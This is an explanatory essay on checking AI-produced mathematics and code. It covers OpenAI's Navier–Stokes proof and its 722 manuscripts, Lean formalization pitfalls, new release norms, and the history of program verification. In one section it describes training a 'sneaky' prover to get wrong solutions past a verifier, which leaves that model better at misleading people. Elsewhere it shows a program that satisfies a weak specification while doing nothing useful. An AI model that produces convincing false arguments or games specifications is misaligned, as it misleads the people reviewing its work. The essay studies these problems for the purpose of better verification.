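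AI may make some of the checking easier. Bastounis and colleagues call the manual comparison delicate and very time-consuming, but when they told GPT-6 Astra that they were worried about Lemma 8.6, it identified the extra derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds. They already suspected that lemma, so this does not show how many mismatches the model would find unprompted or how many false alarms it would raise. Still, an AI that flags differences for a person to confirm would reduce how much that person has to read.

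### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is impossible in general. Their example is a textbook that contains a list of polynomials, each with a variable *n* and some further variables *x₁*, *x₂* and so on. For each one, the textbook defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which the polynomial has no root in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *N* exists:

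- For *x₁*² + *x₂*² − *n*, there are roots when *n* is 0, 1 or 2, but 3 is not a sum of two squares. So *N* = 3 and *r* = 1/4.
- For *x₁* + *x₂* − *n*, there is always a root, namely *x₁* = *n* and *x₂* = 0. So *N* does not exist and *r* has no value.

In the second case the remark has no faithful translation. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Code that uses this function therefore sets *N* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean then confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

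The theorem is that no program can decide whether *N* exists for every polynomial with nine or more of the *x* variables. This remains true even if the program can consult an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. The proof has three main steps:

1. Mathematicians working on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that, for any computer program, there is a polynomial with nine *x* variables that has a root exactly when the program stops on input *n*.
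2. For that polynomial, *N* exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs forever.
3. The device can test inputs one at a time, and it will find such an input if there is one. If the program stops on every input, the search never ends.

The question keeps getting harder, without limit, as definitions become more complicated, so Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

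That is true of a translator that must answer correctly in every case and may never decline. An honest translator could decline when it cannot tell whether *N* exists. Human readers have no general method either, but they manage because authors usually prove that an object exists before using it. Lean has another function for the smallest number that requires such a proof, and a translator could be required to use it. Programmers can prove that particular programs stop despite the halting problem. So we can infer little from the theorem about the chance of error in a paper like OpenAI's, whose objects have explicit constructions. The more practical danger is the default value of 0, which lets a false translation compile without warning.

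Meta's experience is better evidence about current systems. In the spring of 2026 the company said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that, in the algebraic geometry book, the system had proved exactly what was already in mathlib and failed on everything else. Meta had used mostly other AI models to check that the translations were faithful.

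### True, right and understood

Until recently, people had to follow a proof to know whether a theorem was true, so they usually learned something about why it was true. After the Riemann announcement, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and an understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". A careful reading used to establish that a theorem was true, check the written argument and give the reader an understanding of it. The Navier–Stokes theorem is almost certainly true, but it is still unclear whether the written argument is right in places where it departs from the Lean version, and very few people, if any, understood the argument by the autumn.

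In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a keynote at Stanford, Tao used a three-part version of his list of stages: generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Digestion means finding the main ideas, connecting them with earlier work and seeing what else they make possible. Mathematicians never had to ask for it, because whoever spent months finding a proof had usually done much of the digesting too. Tao called a proof that nobody can explain "two-thirds of a proof". When the prose and Lean versions differ, verification itself has two parts, so OpenAI's release may be less than two-thirds of a proof.

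James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano said that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine or how one idea leads to another, but he thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Buckmaster, who is a party to the dispute, called it terribly written. He also described one of his own three rushed papers as "AI slop", so the problem is not limited to one company.

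Tao's keynote includes a smaller example. GPT and a user, Liam Price, solved Erdős problem 1196 with a correct proof of about ten pages. One of its key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a classical result about prime numbers, but the theorem's name never appears in the proof. A human author would have cited the theorem in half a sentence. Instead, readers have to work through the lemma's proof and may mistake it for one of the new ideas.

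eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) records that on 3 September, five days before the announcement, Tao used the Navier–Stokes problem to describe how an AI solution could damage a field. In his scenario, a company runs the whole search privately with enormous computing power, so the problem is solved but mathematics gains almost nothing.

Some of the harm comes from the lack of credit for follow-up work, which Jaffe and Quinn had already complained about. Tao's hypothetical example was a million lines of tangled Lean code that verify the classification of finite simple groups without making the proof understandable. Few people would then volunteer to write a clear version, because they would not be the first to verify the theorem. Nine mathematicians did rewrite the unit-distance proof, but their text was short and the result was new. Anyone who rewrites the Navier–Stokes paper will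 have to work through 166 pages, and OpenAI will still get the credit for the theorem.

Mathematicians disagree about whether it is wrong to release an undigested proof. Alpöge admitted that parts of his summary of the Riemann proof "might make zero sense", and Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous for Alpöge to publish a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari defended him on the grounds that Alpöge had found the proof but did not claim to have written it in the traditional sense. Calegari wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin". His position is reasonable if other people can and will do that work, but weaker if announcements arrive faster than experts can study them. Tao reported that nearly twenty claimed solutions were awaiting assessment on the Erdős website after the release of GPT-5.5, up from one or two at a time.

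AI systems may also move further from familiar methods when they prove harder theorems. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs depend on, in five runs with three models. AI and human proofs were more likely to depend on different results when the proposition needed a more complex proof. If this holds for research problems, human readers will be least familiar with the methods in the proofs that most need their review.

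A year before the Navier–Stokes announcement, *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) proposed that every such proof come with at least one simplified version that a reader with limited resources can follow, and a measure of how far that version departs from the original. OpenAI published a version that was readable only in form, and critics, rather than OpenAI, supplied the measure.

### Training models to be checkable

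AI developers can also try to make the writing itself easier to check. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They had found that training a model only to get correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder for people to follow. They therefore trained three models against one another:

- A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct.
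- A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
- A "sneaky" prover earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the training used no human judges. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

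The experiment could reward correctness because school problems have known answers. For research problems, Lean can now provide that reward signal, but only for the formal version. A reward for clear prose is harder to define. Tao calls exposition a "fuzzier" target than verification and says AI tools have a mixed record at it, though he expects considerable improvement. In his Stanford talk he noted that developers have trained formalizing systems mostly to produce code that compiles, and code can compile without being readable.

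A small verifier would also reward the wrong thing if the aim were understanding. An argument can satisfy it by being broken into many tiny, obvious steps, as Lean proofs already are. Gómez-Serrano complained that he could not tell which steps mattered. A useful test would be closer to Tao's, in which somebody reads the proof, gives a talk on it and answers questions, but each trial takes an expert days or weeks, and a developer would need thousands of trials for training.

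## October to December 2026: 722 manuscripts and new rules of conduct

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in a public GitHub repository. They came from the unreleased model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. By the repository's own count, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and the rest had only prose arguments.

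OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, only as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Navier–Stokes proof had needed many agents, but OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every new paper came from one agent answering one prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who would treat that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

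International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed solutions to famous problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Another manuscript claims that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which states that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, so it follows from Levent Alpöge's Lean-checked proof of the hypothesis in November. The manuscript no longer needs a referee to establish whether its theorem is true, though its method may still be worth reading.

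Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because one group may answer several problems and OpenAI published only results that it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine on this point. Aletheia misread many of Erdős's questions. A model that poses its own questions can't make that mistake, but it may pose ones that nobody needs answered.

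### One sign error and three withdrawals

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one sign error invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes the revisions as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one updated citation.

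OpenAI changed or withdrew 17 of the 722 manuscripts, about 2.4%, within a day. That is a minimum, since outsiders could not have read much in that time. On 29 November, Infobae still named only the three withdrawals, but it cited an article in The Conversation reporting that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose flaws invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

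Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, following Scientific American, credits experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit. If OpenAI is right, it could have avoided the withdrawals by running the audit before it published.

The spread of the error matters more than the number of withdrawals. Frank Quinn argued for strictness because a false statement can invalidate whatever depends on it, and here the dependent papers appeared on the same day as the faulty one. Other people also relied on Vladimir Voevodsky's false lemma in their work, but they had at least studied his paper first. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that the spread did not surprise him and that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

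### How long the reading would take

If each of the 372 groups counts as one main result, 216 results (58%) have no Lean proof. If the same share applies to individual manuscripts, 419 have none. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half the results without full verification.

The closest measurement of reading time is from the second batch of First Proof, whose referees spent about 1.5 expert-days on each solution if they all worked throughout. That figure is probably too low for OpenAI's manuscripts, which address open problems whose answers a referee cannot look up. William Thurston thought a specialist may need days to read a paper of 15 or 20 pages. If two referees each spend a working week on a manuscript, the review takes 10 expert-days.

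First Proof recruited 30 referees for ten problems, or three for each. At that ratio, 216 results would need about 650 specialists. The table compares that number with a group of 30, assuming each referee can spare one day a week.

| Work to check | Expert-days each | Total expert-days | Time with 30 referees | Time with 650 referees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 results | 1.5 | About 330 | 11 weeks | Under a week |
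| 419 manuscripts | 1.5 | About 640 | 21 weeks | 1 week |
| 216 results | 10 | 2,160 | 72 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 419 manuscripts | 10 | 4,190 | 140 weeks | 6 weeks |

The answer therefore ranges from a few days to nearly three years and depends most on the number of referees. The profession is large enough, since more than 600 people replied when a group of mathematicians asked how AI companies should release results like these. But a referee has to know the right subject and want to read the paper. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports, citing an interview in New Scientist. If other specialists react as he did, about three quarters of the manuscripts may wait a long time for a willing reader. Choosing what to read also takes effort, because the list of abstracts is about 40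 pages long.

Reading a result also takes longer than writing it. At the lower estimate, an expert spends about 12 hours on a result that took the model the equivalent of three hours, and the model can work on hundreds of results at once. Checking a proof usually takes less time than finding one, but the reverse is true for the results without Lean proofs.

OpenAI has promised to add Lean proofs as it obtains them. Each one takes a result off the list, though someone must still compare the formal statement with the claim. Adding many quickly may be hard in fields where mathlib lacks the definitions. Refereeing time also doesn't include the time needed to understand the results. The mathematicians Infobae cites agree that understanding all the material could take months or years.

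### What mathematicians asked for

In the nineteenth century, mathematicians dealt with loose analysis by changing their habits. OpenAI's August release suggests that AI also requires new habits, even when proofs are machine-checked. Lean had checked all ten results, but experts who read the manuscripts still objected. According to Scientific American, they said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Lean could not have detected the poor citations or an incorrect claim about earlier progress.

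Mathematicians had already begun to write new rules. In June, 16 of them published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports that the declaration had more than 130 signatories at publication and makes recommendations to individual researchers, organisations, governments and companies. One recommendation is that authors disclose the tools they use. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the declaration's central claim, that mathematicians "have a choice about whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence" and a responsibility to keep the discipline flourishing.

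Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to companies using famous problems to measure their models. They called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which takes time and human contact (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). Hugo Duminil-Copin, a signatory, compared an AI solution to flying someone to the summit of Everest (Hindustan Times, *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*). More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The medallists asked mathematicians, AI companies and the public to deal with the problem urgently, but they did not say what a company should do the next time its model solved something.

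The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which went into that detail, has nine unpaid members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they instead set up an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) responded to suspicions about its independence, writing that OpenAI had not contacted all of the members, that nobody else takes part in their conversations, and that they have signed nothing limiting what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

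AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's release. It opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The rest is advice for companies that continue. The advice is based on more than 600 survey replies and supported by what AGMAI calls a clear plurality.

The advice depends on whether anybody understands the paper. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, it should follow the usual route of a preprint, peer review at a journal and talks to colleagues. If nobody does, the company should search the literature for related ideas, have a model write the proof up in the style of an ordinary paper, and pay for the work of understanding it. Existing non-profit institutions, not the companies or AGMAI, should decide who gets that money.

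### Which rules a program could enforce

Nobody can claim a Lean proof that the kernel rejects, but few of the new rules are as hard to ignore.

| Request | Made by | What a program could check | What people would have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the AI tools used | Leiden Declaration | That the author filled in the form | Whether the answer is true |
| Treat understanding as the goal | Fields medallists | Nothing | All of it |
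| Cite the papers that introduced the ideas | AGMAI | That the cited papers exist | Whether any are missing |
| Write the proof in a conventional, readable style | AGMAI | Layout | Whether a specialist can follow it |
| Give the model's name, prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost | AGMAI | That no item is blank | Whether the details are accurate |
| Formalize the proof as far as possible | AGMAI | That the Lean proof establishes the formal statement | Whether that is the statement in the paper |
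| Use a repository outside the company's control that records changes | AGMAI | Almost all of it | Who counts as independent |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how people chose the problems | AGMAI | Nothing, without the company's logs | Whether the account is complete |

On formalization, AGMAI asks for a separate file that states the theorem, so that Comparator, the program that rechecks suspicious Lean proofs, can test the proof against it. It also suggests a machine-readable index linking each part of the prose to the matching Lean code. Such an index would have helped the three mathematicians who had to find the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof by hand. A program could confirm that every lemma has a link, but a person or another AI system would have to compare the prose with the code.

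Even the request to formalize is an informal norm. A kernel can reject a bad Lean proof, but people decide whether to write one. AGMAI allows a company to publish without a formal proof if formalization would cause unacceptable delay, provided that the company states the proof's status clearly. So the community still decides when the machine check is compulsory, as editors once decided how much of a proof an author had to write out. Formal proof has replaced new norms only for the correctness of the 42%. Mathematicians still depend on conduct for everything else in the release, including whether the 42% are new, properly credited and worth reading.

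OpenAI said AGMAI's recommendations had informed its release, and it followed them in part. It described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, admitted that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and reported the number of problems attempted. But it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results and did not release the prompts, the computing time for each problem or the model's name. It used its own repository, although it said it was still looking at alternatives run by the mathematical community.

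The quality of the writing varied. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who looked at only some of the manuscripts, found that those cited other authors better. This is modest evidence that criticism can change what a company does within weeks.

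OpenAI could leave out the prompts because no one else controlled the repository. A web form could have made a prompt mandatory for every manuscript. The older norms had force because somebody could reject a paper, as the Royal Society did with Oliver Heaviside's. AGMAI states that it has no decision-making power at any company. Journals can reject papers, but OpenAI did not need a journal to publish. An independent repository with required fields would give mathematicians back some of the power to reject papers, if companies agreed to use it.

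### Mathematicians who disagreed

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well." In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of understanding and of valid proof have always changed. Symbolic calculation replaced geometric construction, followed by numerical algorithms, computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups, which is too long for one person to absorb. Because mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully understood, he sees formally verified machine proofs as an addition to their tools. He compares difficult proofs to finding longitude at sea, which was once a major scientific challenge and is now done by satellite navigation.

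Nguyen's employer competes in this field, but his history is largely sound, since the standard of proof has changed before despite objections from eminent mathematicians. His comparison with navigation is weaker. Someone who follows a satellite signal finds out on arrival whether it was right, but a reader of an abstract theorem has no such test unless a kernel has checked the proof. Nguyen's argument therefore covers only the formalized results. The classification is also evidence against his argument, because people relied on it while part of the proof was missing.

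M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the 25 Fields medallists about understanding but found it naive to complain that companies have commercial goals. He said universities judge postdocs by their publication lists and citation counts, so mathematicians had themselves built a system that rewards output before machines became good at producing it. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to call for a change in how the profession rewards people. Jaffe and Quinn had proposed one such change, reserving credit for whoever completes a proof. Something like it would probably do more to reduce the backlog than another statement of principle.

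Gowers holds a Fields Medal too but did not sign the letter. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, starts with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wanted to show that the difference between two successive cubes is never a cube, so he wrote the differences down and then took differences again:

- The cubes are 0, 1, 8, 27, 64.
- Their differences are 1, 7, 19, 37.
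- The differences of those are 6, 12, 18, which go up in equal steps.
- The next row is 6, 6.

Gowers found by experiment that the same procedure on *n*th powers always ends in a constant row, and that the constant is *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, so 3! = 6). He got nowhere with the theorem but learned a lot from trying. The medallists were defending this use of problems, so he evidently shares their view of what a hard problem can teach. Four days after he published the post, AGMAI announced its existence, with Gowers as a member. Its request that companies stop testing problems on private models is more specific than anything in the medallists' appeal for urgent discussion. In Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, he compares AI's progress to an approaching tsunami whose size researchers can see before they feel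 it, and says that within a year AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher.

Other mathematicians welcomed the October release. Michael Douglas of Harvard University told Scientific American that it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes solution.

The Association for Human Mathematics went furthest in the other direction and called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its statement described the publication of more than 700 files at once as a show of power, not of scholarship. Tao, who had signed the medallists' letter and has long encouraged mathematicians to use AI, shared the statement. Refusing to cooperate is an old sanction that needs no machine, and it would do OpenAI some harm, because the company can produce and formalize proofs without outside mathematicians but needs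 them to decide which results matter and to explain them to everyone else.

Unlike the boycott, AGMAI is based on its members' belief that they can improve releases that will happen anyway. The better citations that Pasten noticed slightly support this belief. But readers may mistake advice for approval. Engadget wrote that "OpenAI's new advisory group" had confirmed the breakthroughs, although International Business Times Australia reported that AGMAI had not endorsed the findings. A company could therefore gain credibility from advice that it had only partly followed.

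## 1979 to 2026: programs and other work that is not a theorem

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contained theorems, so a proof assistant could in principle check all of them. AI systems mostly produce other work, such as computer programs, data analyses and reports, often for readers who have little time to check it. Programs are the closest of these to mathematics, and computer scientists were arguing about whether anyone could prove them correct long before AI systems wrote any.

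### The case against proving programs

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that mathematicians believe a theorem because of a social process, not formal logic. Someone with a new proof explains it to colleagues, and their reaction decides whether it gets written up. Referees read it, and then a wider audience does. People who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it, and their confidence grows with each step.

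"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. A third group later found a new proof that supported the American result. A proof assistant's kernel could probably settle such a dispute today, but in 1979 it took more mathematicians to do so.

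Program verification uses formal logic to prove that a program meets its specification. De Millo and colleagues argued that it could never have a social process like the one mathematicians use to check proofs. A 300-line program might come with 20,000 lines of proof, and nobody would read them, explain them to a friend or borrow an idea from them. They expected an automatic verifier to return "NOT VERIFIED" every time a programmer gave it real software.

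They also had two objections about specifications:

- A customer's requirement is informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal too.
- Proving that a program matches its specification is worth something only if people wrote the two independently. In practice, programmers change the program in light of the specification, or the specification in light of the program's failures.

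In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a manager in business computing thanked the journal for the article's explanation of why he should not look for formal proofs that his company's programs were correct. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also replied that year. Commenting later on his own *Letter to the Editor*, he said the article made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions, because it compared a reasonable approach that ignored verification with a view of verification that only naive enthusiasts held.

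The prediction about verifiers was wrong, as the next example shows. A small kernel and a second, independent checker give people good reason to trust a proof they haven't read, which De Millo and colleagues thought could only be done on blind faith. Their two points about specifications have held up much better, and apply with more force when one AI system writes both the specification and the program.

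### Proofs and machines

In *Program verification*, the philosopher Fetzer (1988) objected that logic alone cannot guarantee what a running program will do. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. A proof that a method of adding two numbers always gives the right sum does not stop a faulty chip from answering 5 to 2 + 2.

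In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous." They said Fetzer had attacked a claim nobody made, since verification researchers did not promise an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that well-known computer scientists, including Tony Hoare, had promised something very like it. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive.

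Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the argument works only against somebody who believes verification makes testing unnecessary. Newton's theorems are also about a simplified model of the planets, and engineers used them to land people on the moon. The two sides were closer on this point than their tone suggested, because both accepted that a proof covers a model of the machine. The practical question is therefore how much the model leaves out.

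### What seL4 proves and assumes

seL4 is the small core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do to the machine and to each other. It is a kernel in a different sense from Lean's. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, it had 8,700 lines of code in the C language when its developers first completed the proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of program. By 2015, as the developers added features and proved more about them, the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines.

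The proof shows that the C code always does what an abstract specification says it should, which implies that it never crashes. The proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked every step. Isabelle had therefore verified a working system, which De Millo and colleagues had said would never happen with a real program.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers took for granted. The main items are:

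- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on one family of processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the system in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, nobody learns them from how long operations take.

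The developers concede that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world"; a cosmic ray could change the contents of memory, for example. Fetzer was right about this, but the developers reply that someone deciding whether to trust the system can examine a short list instead of many thousands of lines of code.

Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4, what people still test. Klein's list included performance, the parts outside the proof, and whether the interface is "what was intended". No proof can replace that last test, because it checks the specification itself. As far as Paulson knows, nobody has found bugs in verified code itself. Researchers who looked for bugs in CompCert, a largely verified compiler for C, found them in the unverified parts.

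*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in February 2017 an autonomous helicopter using verified software to defend against cyberattacks flew around the hills near a Boeing site in Arizona without the safety pilot touching the controls. One flight is little evidence about safety, but it counters the claim that nobody could ever verify software that does a real job.

### Specifying a sort and specifying a report

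Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers. An obvious specification is that the output is in order, meaning that each number is no larger than any number after it. This program meets the specification:

```
def cheat (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem cheat_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (cheat xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a program that ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem states that the program's output is always in order. An empty list has no numbers that could be out of order, and the last line cites the library's proof of that fact. Lean accepts the theorem, although the program is useless.

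The specification must therefore also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with the same number of copies of each item. Requiring only the same set of numbers would be too weak. For the input [3, 1, 2, 1], the output [1, 2, 3] is in order and contains every number in the input and no others, but it has lost a 1. In Lean the correct condition is `(cheat xs).Perm xs`, and the cheating program fails it for any nonempty list.

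The two conditions together leave only one possible answer. A rearrangement in increasing order has to start with the smallest number, followed by the smallest of those that remain, and so on. For [3, 1, 2, 1] that gives [1, 1, 2, 3]. Any program that provably meets both conditions for every list is a correct sort, no matter who or what wrote it. It may still be too slow. A program that tries every arrangement of 20 different numbers might have to check 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them, which takes about 77 years at a billion a second. A specification can also cover speed by limiting the number of steps.

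The same approach fails for a request such as "write a helpful report on whether our town should replace its buses". One could try adding conditions again:

- The report contains no false statements. A blank page meets this condition.
- It makes at least ten true statements about the town's buses and cites a source for each. Ten facts about the colour of the seats are enough.
- It covers everything that matters to the decision. This rules out the seats, but "matters" is as vague as "helpful", and a person has to judge it.

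The specification for sorting could be complete because both conditions concern only the input and the output. Whether a report is helpful depends on what the buses cost, what the councillors already know, and whether the emphasis would mislead them. Many reports would also be good, so no list of conditions would narrow them to one. Even a definition of "helpful" that most people accepted would be hard to test, because someone would have to check the facts about the buses.

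Parts of a report can be specified. A program can check that the totals add up, that the cited documents exist and that quotations match them. These checks are worth running because they let a reader concentrate on the argument. Many programs are harder to specify than a sort but easier than a report. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. That specification is long and tedious, but people can write it. The same paper cites an estimate that more than half the code in real systems deals with user interfaces and error messages. Whether an error message is clear is much harder to specify, as is whether a report is helpful.

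### AI systems that write verified code

For most software, a proof has cost more than the bugs it would prevent. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have little reason to pay for proofs. He expects AI to change this because coding assistants are getting good at writing proofs as well as programs. An expert still had to guide them in December 2025, but Kleppmann could imagine full automation within a few years. Willison (2025) agreed that AI-written code could benefit greatly from verification. He pointed to a JetBrains Research study that found promising results for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in Dafny, Nagini and Verus. These tools let programmers write specifications next to their code.

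*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) tested models on a larger set of tasks. Models received a formal specification and had to write a program and a proof that the program met it. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A person or an earlier project had supplied the specifications, so the test left out writing them, which is the hardest step for many real programs.

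Another 2025 benchmark, VERINA, included that step. It has 189 programming tasks in Lean, and models had to write the program, the specification and the proof. The best model wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half the tasks and completed fewer than one proof in twenty on its first attempt. The figure for proofs is almost certainly out of date, because AI systems have since written millions of lines of Lean. The figure for specifications may have improved too, but better provers do not make specifications more accurate. If half the specifications are wrong, even a perfect prover would verify half the programs against the wrong specification.

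Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, describes two overwhelming obstacles to programming with AI, hallucination and the difficulty of specifying goals. He proposes combining AI with formal specification and proof. Proof can catch a hallucinated step in a program, but someone still has to state the goal.

The old objection about independence now becomes serious. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that takes 10% off orders "over $100", and an AI model wrongly includes orders of exactly $100. If the model writes both the program and the specification, the program will charge $90 for a $100 order, the specification will require it, and the proof that they agree will be valid. The owner loses $10 on each such order. A specification written by someone else would probably have exposed the mistake. So would a few test cases from the owner, who knows what a $100 order should cost without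 reading any code.

### Reviewing code without proofs

Most programmers rely on code review instead of proofs. A colleague reads a proposed change (a "pull request") before it becomes part of the product. This is software's closest equivalent to refereeing, and companies can measure it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare each person's output before and after adoption, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

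The company reached its target after ten months, though by the researchers' cautious estimate AI use accounted for an increase of about 1.5 times per developer, not two. Review changed as follows:

| Measure | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
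| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Based on the percentages in the table, for every 100 pull requests at the start, the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment from a human reviewer also rose, from about 39 to about 65, but this fell behind the growth in pull requests. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number approved without a comment.

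The code did not get obviously worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Voevodsky's false lemma also caused no visible trouble for six years. The company was unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use, so other companies may see smaller changes.

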